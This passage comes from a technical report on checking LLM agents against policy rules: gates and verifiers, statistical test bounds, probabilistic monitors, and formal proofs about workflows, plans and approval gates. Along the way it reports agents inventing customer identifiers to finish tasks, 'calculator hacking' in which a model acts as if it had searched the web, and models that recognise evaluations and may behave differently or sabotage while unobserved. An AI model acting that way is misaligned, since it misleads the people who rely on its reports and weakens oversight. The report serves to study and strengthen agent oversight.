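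| The same, but the gate also wrongly refuses calls in 8 tasks that had been safe successes, and the agent fails them | 48 | 0 | 52 |

Every gated row has perfect conformance, but the safe success rate ranges from 48% to 56%. More generally, let r be the share of unsafe successes that the agent manages to redo within the rules, and f the share of safe successes lost to wrongful refusals. If the gate stops every violation and the tasks that failed before still fail, then

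SSR with the gate = SSR + r·USR − f·SSR

In the last row, this is 50 + 0.2 × 30 − 0.16 × 50 = 48. A gate therefore raises safe success only if the agent recovers from enough correct refusals to make up for the wrongful ones.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found almost no safe success on the benchmark Kamath and colleagues used. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each task. In one set-up, the model called tools directly. In another, the same model also acted as planner and verifier. The verifier had the policy rules in its prompt and could reject a proposed call and explain why.

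| Model and domain | SR without verifier | SSR without verifier | SR with verifier | SSR with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant calls for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The verifier set-ups also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and Sah and colleagues call this extra token use the "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues use the same term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

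Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and the verifier did not raise it by much.

Invented identifiers account for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail. In one run without the verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the lookup, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. The verifier might not have blocked this lookup, because it is prompted to approve every search for a customer's identity. A verifier can therefore catch nearly all the violations it checks for while most successful runs still break a rule.

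Sah and colleagues suggest that a program should refuse any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session. They did not test this.

The system also did not always enforce the verifier's rejections. After three in a row, it executed the agent's latest proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting those runs as failures would have removed one success.

There is little evidence on how well the agents recovered after the verifier rejected a call on safety grounds. GPT-OSS-20B completed the task after 32% of the 25 such rejections in the airline domain and after none of the three in retail.

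### Why the two results differ

Most of the difference between the two studies existed before any enforcement. GPT-5 completed 66.1% of its tasks while following the rules without Agent-C, whereas neither small model exceeded 3% without a verifier. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded unsafely on 21.2% of tasks and never succeeded safely. By the formula above, if the agent had recovered in a fifth of those unsafe cases, even a perfect gate would have raised its safe success rate to only about 4%.

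The studies also counted different things as violations. Kamath and colleagues checked the rules they had encoded for Agent-C, while Sah and colleagues used an audit program that also checked for invented identifiers and missing customer confirmations. A run that passes the first check might fail the second, so 70.6% and 0.6% are not directly comparable.

The kind of checker probably matters too. Kamath and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks with several guards. Its utility (compliant completion) was 25.52% with no guard, 37.39% with AgentSpec, 53.31% with Agent-C and 9.57% with DynaGuard. AgentSpec and Agent-C check explicit rules, while DynaGuard relies on a language model's judgement, as did the verifier in the other study. Since Qwen3-32B is not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, the result also suggests that enforcement can help models well below the frontier.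 However, Agent-C's developers ran this comparison.

Dantas and colleagues note that the finding about blocked actions and safe completion rests on this one study, which nobody has replicated, and they give the finding their lowest certainty rating. A better test would run the same models on the same tasks with both kinds of checker and have an independent audit program score every run.

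## What a sample of test runs supports

The studies of gates report how agents behaved on a few hundred benchmark tasks, whereas a firm that deploys an agent needs to know about runs that have not happened yet. Testing can tell the firm something about those runs, but only through statistics. A tester chooses a distribution D of runs, such as the requests that partners typically make, draws a sample from it and counts violations. The sample gives an estimate of

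p = Pr( a run drawn from D violates φ )

Testing a sample of runs gives an estimate of p, the probability that a run violates the property, which a monitor does not provide. Unlike a proof about a model, however, a test cannot rule out rare violations, because p could be small but above zero no matter how many sampled runs comply.

### No violations in 300 runs

Suppose the firm tests its document agent on 300 requests and finds no unapproved attachment. If each run independently violates the rule with probability p, the chance that all n runs comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

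(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. An agent with a higher violation rate would fail such a test more than 95% of the time, so the firm can reasonably rule out higher rates. It cannot rule out a rate just below 1%, which would mean almost 100 violations in 10,000 runs. The result also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance depends partly on how plausible each rate was before the test.

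| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on p | Violations this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so the firm needs about three million clean runs to claim "at most one violation in a million runs". If it finds one violation among them, it needs about 4.7 million runs in total to make the same claim. If it then repairs the agent, it has to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

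Retesting until a version passes also weakens the claim. A version with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test. If the firm tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

A firm needs fewer test runs if it samples only those in which a violation is possible. If the agent sends attachments outside the firm in only 1% of its runs, it cannot break the approval rule in the others. The firm can draw 300 runs from that 1%, and if they all comply, the bound over all runs is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, similarly suggests oversampling conversations in which rare failures are likely and then correcting for the bias. Without oversampling, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of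 appearing in a simulation of one million.

Another option is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour, fits a statistical distribution to the highest estimates and extends it to the scale of a deployment. The paper argues that nobody can build a test set of billions of queries, but that forecasting at that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation. The forecasts can still be wrong if the test set contains nothing like the worst queries in deployment.

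### Small risks over many steps

Violations accumulate over the steps of a run just as a monitor's false alarms do. If each step independently has probability q of a violation, the chance of at least one in k steps is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.1% and k = 200, about 18% of runs would contain a violation. The same agent could score 99.9% on a benchmark that counts compliant steps and 82% on one that counts compliant runs. If the test runs had only 20 steps, about 2% of them would contain a violation, which would understate the risk in 200-step runs. To keep that risk below 1%, the chance of a violation at each step would have to be no more than about 0.005%.

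The steps in a real run are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a policy at the start may break it at every later step, while most other runs contain no violation. If the average risk per step is 0.1%, the share of 200-step runs with a violation could be anywhere from 0.1%, if those runs have a violation at every step, to 20%, if no run contains more than one. Testing whole runs of realistic length estimates this share directly.

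### When the bound does not carry over

Dependence between runs can also weaken the bound. Suppose the firm's 300 runs consist of 30 requests with ten runs each. If the request alone determines whether the agent complies, the firm has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5%. Repeating requests still helps to measure how much the agent's behaviour varies on a given request.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models on custom behavioural policies. GPT-4o's violation rate was 0.2% with single messages and 0.1% in simple longer conversations. When an attacking program planned the conversations, GPT-4o failed on 25.1% of the required behaviours under at least one of five strategies. These figures are compatible because they concern different distributions. An attacker looks for inputs on which an agent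 fails, so a low average failure rate on ordinary requests gives little protection against attacks.

Tests that search for failures have the opposite bias. Anthropic warns against relying on the frequencies from one of its audits, because it deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to particular models. A model may have a low failure rate only because nobody found the scenario that would make it fail.

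Williams and colleagues measured how well a test that closely copies real use can predict a model's behaviour after release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those after release. Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

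The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live product. A confidence bound would not have allowed for these differences, because it covers only random sampling error. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they were closer to the real rates for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

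For agents, the test must also reproduce the tools. In a second experiment, on internal coding work at OpenAI, a language model simulated the tools' responses. A second model compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose wrongly in only 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator had access to the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

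A test result can also go out of date. In the ChatGPT data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed system prompts during these deployments. The document agent's rate could likewise change if the firm edits the prompt, adds a tool or takes on a new kind of client.

Finally, a person or program has to recognise each violation. If a scorer detects a fraction d of violations, 300 runs without a flag support a bound of 0.99%/d on the violation rate. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed flagged about 70% of successful attacks. A scorer that sensitive would give a bound of 1.4%, or higher if it missed a whole class of violation. False alarms create extra work but don't make the bound wrong if a person reviews the flags.

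### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish tests from deployment may behave differently in each. If it does, the firm's 300 clean runs would bound its violation rate only in tests.

Recent models are good at recognising conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed conversations. It cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned unprompted about being evaluated in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use.

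A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and the copy of their post on OpenAI's site cites cases involving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a model built for research, which produces a recognisable marker in some of its outputs. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to nearly zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. These results show that a single sentence can change a measured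 rate, but they do not show how often ordinary models behave this way.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make its tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The simulations copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a coding agent. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell the simulations from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The rates for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

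Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false positive. The researchers acknowledge that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was confident of not being caught. More runs of the same scenarios would not rule this out, because a model that recognises the scenario can behave well in all of them.

### How often models follow their developers' documents

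Several studies have used such samples to test whether models follow the documents that describe their intended behaviour. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 generated test prompts for each statement in a document, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. A language model then judged whether each answer complied.

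Their main measure is whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document, as judged by the developer's own model. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Google's document was the set of rules for Sparrow, an older chatbot. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it's unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

Some of the recorded failures came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI's document told models to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues regard these verdicts as too literal, since CPR would prevent the harm.

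Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. If the prompts were a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly three percentage points on each of the last two scores, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

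The evidence is much weaker for individual clauses. The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and if a model complied on three out of three, its violation rate could still be as high as 63%. SpecEval uses 20 prompts per statement, but even if every answer complied, the rate could still be as high as 14%. Guo and Wolfe also caution that their scores are not weighted by real-world use, and their prompts include no adversarial or agentic cases.

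Such scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and gave them to twelve models. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent when the models disagreed strongly. The paper attributes the problem partly to contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, so a low score in these scenarios may reflect flaws in the specification as well as a model's failure to follow it.

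*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a post from the Aithos Foundation, tests agents with tools such as email and customer records. In one scenario, an executive tells the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The share of runs in which agents violated their own developer's usage policy ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. These rates are based on raw verdicts from language-model judges, and most of the policies are rules for customers rather than descriptions of how the model will behave. A reader also objected that the agents were generally following instructions to do the prohibited thing. The rates therefore apply to situations where an instruction conflicts with a policy, and an agent that rarely meets such conflicts would commit far fewer violations.

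Chan doubts that a difference between 95% and 98% adherence would necessarily be meaningful, and proposes that developers also report adherence after deployment. Those figures would come from the situations users encounter, but they would still depend on the scorer.

### Probabilities learned from runs

Test runs can also show which situations tend to lead to a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses test runs to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. People choose a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In the paper's household agent example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to the stove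 being on, which gives a probability of about 17%.

For the document agent, a small chain might look like this:

| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Finished safely | 90% |
| Drafting | Unapproved file attached | 10% |
| Unapproved file attached | Sent without approval | 30% |
| Unapproved file attached | Drafting (the agent removes the file) | 70% |

Let x be the probability of finishing safely from "drafting", and y the probability from "unapproved file attached". Then x = 0.9 + 0.1y and y = 0.7x, so x ≈ 97% and y ≈ 68%. If the firm sets a threshold of 70%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent attaches an unapproved file. An ordinary check of the approval rule would not detect a violation until the agent sent the file.

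ProbGuard's developers tested this on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

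Warnings reduced unsafe runs by about two thirds and kept about four fifths of the completed tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite this reduction as evidence that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

In a driving simulator whose control software does not use a language model, ProbGuard warned of every violation in the seven scenarios tested. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. Higher thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at a threshold of 50% and 100% at 70%.

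AgentGuard, the system Koohestani proposes, keeps updating its model of the agent while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result. For example, an agent may choose to run a test suite, which then passes, fails or times out. After each update, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates quantities such as the expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. A very high number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

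One of the quantities AgentGuard calculates is the *maximum* probability of success, which is the probability if the agent makes the best possible choices from then on. An agent that chooses badly will succeed less often. For a safety rule, the firm would want the maximum probability of a violation, which is the probability if the agent makes the worst choices. Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on one program-repair agent and does not measure how accurate its predictions are.

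### Why a proof about a learned model inherits its errors

A model checker can prove that the document agent's chain has less than a 4% chance of reaching an unapproved send from "drafting". The proof is correct for the chain, but the 30% in the table might come from only ten visits to "unapproved file attached", three of which ended in a send. If the true probability is 50%, ten visits will show three or fewer sends about 17% of the time. The agent's real chance of reaching an unapproved send from "drafting" would then be 5.3%, which is above the 4% bound proved for the chain.

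More runs reduce this error, and there are formulas for how many are enough. Let P̂ be the probability of a safe run in the learned chain and P the probability in the true one. ProbGuard's learning procedure aims for

Pr( | P̂ − P | ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is over the runs used for learning. For an error of at most ε = 10 percentage points with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ProbGuard's developers calculate that the driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs each and the household models 530 to about 100,000. They used 30 per scenario or task, so their results show that the warnings were useful in these tests but do not come with the guarantee. Even with it, a calculated safety of 97% could mean a true value of 87%.

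Updating the model during deployment, as AgentGuard does, helps when the agent changes, but old data can make the model's estimates slow to reflect the change. Suppose the agent has broken a rule on 10 of 1,000 visits to a state, and a new version then breaks it on 10% of visits. After 100 more visits, a learner that weights all visits equally estimates the violation rate at 1.8%.

More test runs can't correct a model whose states leave out something important. ProbGuard acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of states or an agent whose behaviour depends on earlier history. For example, the document agent might send an unapproved file on 90% of its visits to "unapproved file attached" when a partner has ignored two requests for approval, but on 10% of its other visits. If a quarter of the visits follow ignored requests, the average is 30%, and even a million runs would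 produce roughly that figure. The chain would then apply 30% to the visits that follow ignored requests, which is a third of the true risk in the runs where the firm most needs a warning.

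## What is proved when a property is verified

A Markov chain learned from test runs can have the wrong probabilities or leave out a state that matters. Engineers can instead write a model of the system, or extract one from the software around the language model, and prove that a property holds for every run of the system model.

There are two main ways to verify a property. In model checking, a program searches all reachable states of a model of the system for a violation. In theorem proving, someone derives the property from the system's definition in steps that a program can check. A language model can propose these steps. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody needs to trust them, because the checking program rejects a wrong proof. The paper also reports that the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, which used to take specialists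 a lot of work.

When a developer calls an agent "verified", the proof usually concerns one part of the agent, such as a decision program, a workflow, a policy or a gate. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't change what they cover.

### Model-checking the approval rule

Suppose the firm's document agent is preparing a message to a client's lawyer. It can attach the draft contract or the fee schedule, and it can swap one for the other. The partner will approve the draft but never the fee schedule. The mail tool sends the message on request once the partner has approved it. An engineer can describe every state of this system by two facts:

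| State | File in the message | Partner has approved the draft | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | Attach the draft (to 2) or the fee schedule (to 3) |
| 2 | Draft | No | Partner approves (to 4); agent swaps files (to 3) |
| 3 | Fee schedule | No | Agent swaps files (to 2) |
| 4 | Draft | Yes | Send the draft; agent swaps files (to 5) |
| 5 | Fee schedule | Yes | Send the fee schedule; agent swaps files (to 4) |

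The model checker starts in state 1 and follows every possible step. It reaches states 2 and 3, then 4, then 5. Whenever a step sends a file, it checks whether the partner has approved that file for the lawyer. The send in state 4 passes. The send in state 5 fails, and the checker returns the path that led there as a counterexample:

1. The agent attaches the draft.
2. The partner approves it.
3. The agent replaces the draft with the fee schedule.
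4. The mail tool sends the fee schedule.

The fault is in the mail tool, which checks that the partner approved the message, while the firm's rule concerns the file. Testers would miss this if the agent never swapped files in their sample. The firm can fix the fault by storing the file's hash with the approval and having the mail tool compare hashes before sending. State 5 then has no send step. The checker visits the same five states and finds no violation, which verifies the rule for this model. The model has infinitely many runs, since the agent can swap files back and forth forever, but all of them stay within these five states.

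The table allows every step the agent could take in each state, and the checker explores them all, so the engineer never had to predict when the language model would swap files. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes this as treating the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle". The resulting proof holds for any language model, including one that follows an attacker's instructions. But it can only establish properties that hold even for the worst possible outputs. "The agent eventually sends the draft" is false here, because the table allows the agent to swap files forever.

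Real systems have many more states. Ten files and ten recipients make 100 combinations, each of which the partner may or may not have approved. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of approvals, or about 10³⁰, even without counting which file the message carries. This growth is known as *state explosion*. Engineers limit it by leaving out details, assuming that some situations never occur, or using formulas to reason about many states at once. Here, approvals of different files don't affect one another, so the engineer could also check a single arbitrary file and recipient and argue that the others behave the same way.

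### A decision program

Model checking applies most directly to agents whose decisions come from an explicit program. A belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent has beliefs, goals and plans of the form "if you believe this, do that". Programmers can write such an agent in the GWENDOLEN language and check it with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF's formulas extend temporal logic with operators for what the agent believes, wants, intends and does. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, note that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent.

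Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. Other software reduces the sensor data to these two beliefs, which leaves only four cases to explore. The property to verify is that the agent tries to stop if it believes there is an obstacle. If the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, the agent follows the path when it perceives both an obstacle and a path, and AJPF finds that case. Dennis reports that the method typically catches mistakes of this kind, where the program doesn't properly settle what to do when several things happen together.

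Once the programmer has corrected the priority, AJPF proves that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. As with Fisher and Dennis's unmanned aircraft, the proof covers only the agent's choice, so the vehicle may still not stop if the image classifier misses the obstacle or the brakes fail.

The proof also needs a model of how beliefs change. Dennis usually lets the environment add and remove beliefs at random, as was done above for the language model. This takes a lot of computation. In one example, a cruise control can perceive four things: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car has reached the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. Each time the car acts, it may perceive any of 16 combinations, so there are 4,096 possible sequences over three actions. Many sequences lead to the same state, but AJPF still had to explore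 4,906 states, which took 32 minutes.

Dennis checked that if the car ever believes it is safe to accelerate, then from any later point it will eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking. This is a liveness property, so no monitor could confirm or refute it on an unfinished run, but a model checker can prove it.

When Dennis assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, the search shrank to 1,677 states and took about eight minutes. The result holds only if drivers behave that way, so Dennis uses the same description of the environment to generate a monitor that raises an alarm when they don't.

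Proofs about separate components can sometimes add up to a claim about the whole system. Dennis considers a search-and-rescue rover that should drive to its charger when it needs to recharge, and breaks this requirement into smaller ones:

- If the plan agent believes the battery is low and is not already heading for the charger, it sends a recharge message.
- If the goal agent believes a recharge is needed, it sets the charger as the target.
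- Every route from the route planner includes the target.
- If the plan agent believes the charger is the target and has a route there, it tells the control system to follow the route.

AJPF can check the statements about the two agents. The route planner is not a BDI agent, so Dennis used a different formal method for it. Someone must still show that the recharge message produces the right belief in the goal agent. Even then, the chain shows at most that a command is sent to the control system, not that the rover reaches its charger.

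Agents based on language models have no such list of plans. Foster distinguishes systems that execute a policy fixed in advance from agents that use a goal, their observations and the available tools to generate a course of action at run time. A model checker can't read an LLM agent's plans in its source code because they don't exist until the agent runs, but it can examine the software around the model.

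### A workflow graph

Many developers build agents as workflow graphs. Each node is a step, such as a call to a language model, a tool call or a human review, and each edge shows which step may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from agents written in four common frameworks and checks them before the agent runs.

Some checks concern only the shape of the graph. In one example, an agent sorts incoming email into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer added a drafting step for normal mail but forgot to connect it to the sending step, so normal emails never get a reply. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

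Other checks concern the order of events. Agentproof turns each rule, such as "never call the tool that deletes a database table", into a small automaton much like Schneider's. It steps through the graph and the automaton together, recording every reachable pair of node and automaton state. If the rule is not broken in any of these pairs, no path through the graph breaks it, whichever branch the language model chooses.

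A graph with V nodes and an automaton with Q states have at most V × Q pairs, so the search is fast. No test had more than 24 pairs. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. There is no state explosion because the graph contains no data: it records that the agent sends a file, but not which file.

The fee schedule can be sent without review for the same reason. In one possible workflow, the agent attaches a file, a partner reviews it, the language model revises the message and a tool sends it. Every path to the sending tool passes through a human, so the graph would pass even the strictest human-approval check, although the model can swap the files after the review.

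Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, deliberately including known mistakes. Five (28%) had structural defects, such as dead ends or an exit the agent could never reach, and ten (56%) failed a rule requiring human approval. These results show that the tool finds such defects, but they don't measure how common the defects are in practice. Some of the ten failures were also debatable because the task carried little risk.

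The human-approval rule in that test is weak because it requires only that the graph contain a human step somewhere. A workflow in which a person reviews marketing copy, while contracts go out on another branch without review, would satisfy it. Agentproof has a stricter optional check, which deletes all the human steps and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. Both checks rely on recognising human steps correctly. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies them by looking for "human" in the step's name, so it would mistake a human step called "partner_review" for a call to a language model.

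One of the ordering rules shows how a correct proof can miss the point. Agentproof's rule language cannot refer to the past. Its developers wrote the requirement that deployments need approval as

deploy → F approve

This is the mistranslation of the approval rule that allows approval to come after deployment. Agentproof also reports a violation only if the agent deploys again before anyone approves the first deployment, so a workflow that deploys once without ever requesting approval would pass.

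Agentproof reports a path that breaks a rule even if the real software would never take it, for example because two branches on the path depend on conditions that can't both be true. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many of these false alarms occur. The analysis is *sound*, meaning that a rule it passes holds on every path, but not *complete*, because it can fail to confirm a rule that holds in practice.

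*AgentVerify* also describes the software around the language model as a finite-state machine, but its experiments check recorded traces against temporal formulas. In this report's terms, that is monitoring after the fact. The checks gave the right verdict in 13 of 15 scenarios, reported as a "verification accuracy" of 86.67%. A proof about every run of a model has no accuracy rate, because it either succeeds or fails.

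### A policy or a plan

A proof can also concern the code that decides whether an action is allowed. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a Python function. It also writes preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

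{Pre} p {Post}

which means that if the function p starts in a state where Pre is true, it ends in a state where Post is true. For the approval rule, p could take a recipient, a hash and the list of approvals, and return "allow" or "deny". The postcondition would be that p returns "allow" only if the list contains that recipient with that hash. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and tries again.

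Nagini's proof covers the step from the function's inputs to its decision, but not how another language model fills in those inputs from the agent's text while the agent works. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text is a request to email alex@example.com and a person identified only by name, and the sample answer includes an address for that person that appears nowhere in the text. If such a guess is wrong, the proved function will check the wrong recipient, even though its decision is correct for the input it received. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model that writes the conditions may get them wrong, and that a user has to check them by hand.

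VeriGuard's experiments show little about what the proof itself adds. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, the generated policies cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and further checks cut it to zero before the formal verification step. A language model that judged the same information without writing any code also stopped every attack, although it let the agent finish fewer tasks. On a second benchmark, which restricts what certain users may do on the web, VeriGuard with GPT-4o still made the wrong decision in about 5% of cases. Proving that the code meets its conditions cannot rule out such errors, because the fault may lie in the conditions or in the extracted inputs.

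SOTERIA (He et al.) applies proof to the agent's plan. A language model writes the plan as a set of states, with tool calls leading from one to the next under stated conditions. Before the agent calls any tool, the Dafny verifier checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. A faulty plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires a check that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip. Dafny cannot prove that every path includes this check, so the system rejects the plan and the language model has to repair it. Dafny would also reject a plan with one branch for "less than 24 hours" and another for "more than 24 hours", because the agent would have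 no branch to follow if the customer had booked exactly 24 hours ago.

Dafny finds these faults by reasoning about the condition "hours ≤ 24" as a formula that covers every allowed number of hours at once, rather than trying each one. This avoids one source of state explosion. He and colleagues also split large plans into smaller ones, such as a cancellation and a refund. Dafny proves what each small plan guarantees, then uses only that guarantee instead of rechecking the steps.

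The proof covers runs in which the agent follows the plan and the tools behave as described. But the language model carrying out the plan may depart from it, and if repairs keep failing, SOTERIA proceeds with a plan that Dafny has only partly verified. A gate therefore also checks every call against the policy. Across 207 tasks and four models, SOTERIA's agents broke none of the encoded rules, while the other methods complied at most 93% of the time. As with Agent-C, the gate alone could explain the perfect compliance. The plans probably contributed more to task completion. SOTERIA completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark, though this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a plan from that of proving it correct.

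### A gate, whatever the model outputs

The approval rule for a gate has a proof short enough to give in full. The gate keeps a set A of approved pairs (r,h), which is empty at the start, and works as follows:

- When a partner approves file h for recipient r, the log records approve(r,h) and the gate adds (r,h) to A.
- When the agent proposes send(r,h), the gate sends the file and records this in the log if (r,h) is in A. Otherwise it refuses.
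- Nothing else changes A or sends a file.

The aim is to show that after any number of steps, two statements are true:

1. For every pair (r,h) in A, the log contains approve(r,h).
2. Every send(r,h) in the log has an earlier approve(r,h).

The proof is by induction. At the start, A and the log are both empty, so both statements are true. Now assume that they are true after n steps, and consider every kind of step that could come next:

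| Next step | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A partner approves h for r | Still true: the log has the approval for the new pair | Still true: no new send |
| The agent proposes send(r,h), and (r,h) is in A | Still true: A has not changed | Still true: by statement 1, the log already has approve(r,h) |
| The agent proposes send(r,h), and (r,h) is not in A | Still true: A has not changed | Still true: the gate refuses |
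| Anything else | Still true: A has not changed | Still true: no new send |

Both statements are therefore true after n + 1 steps, and so after any number of steps. Statement 2 is the approval rule.

The proof makes no assumption about how the language model chooses its proposals, so it holds even if the model is mistaken, random or under an attacker's control. Because r and h stand for any recipient and any file, the proof also covers any number of recipients and files, with no state explosion. But it requires the gate to compute h from the exact file it sends. Otherwise the agent could again swap the files after approval.

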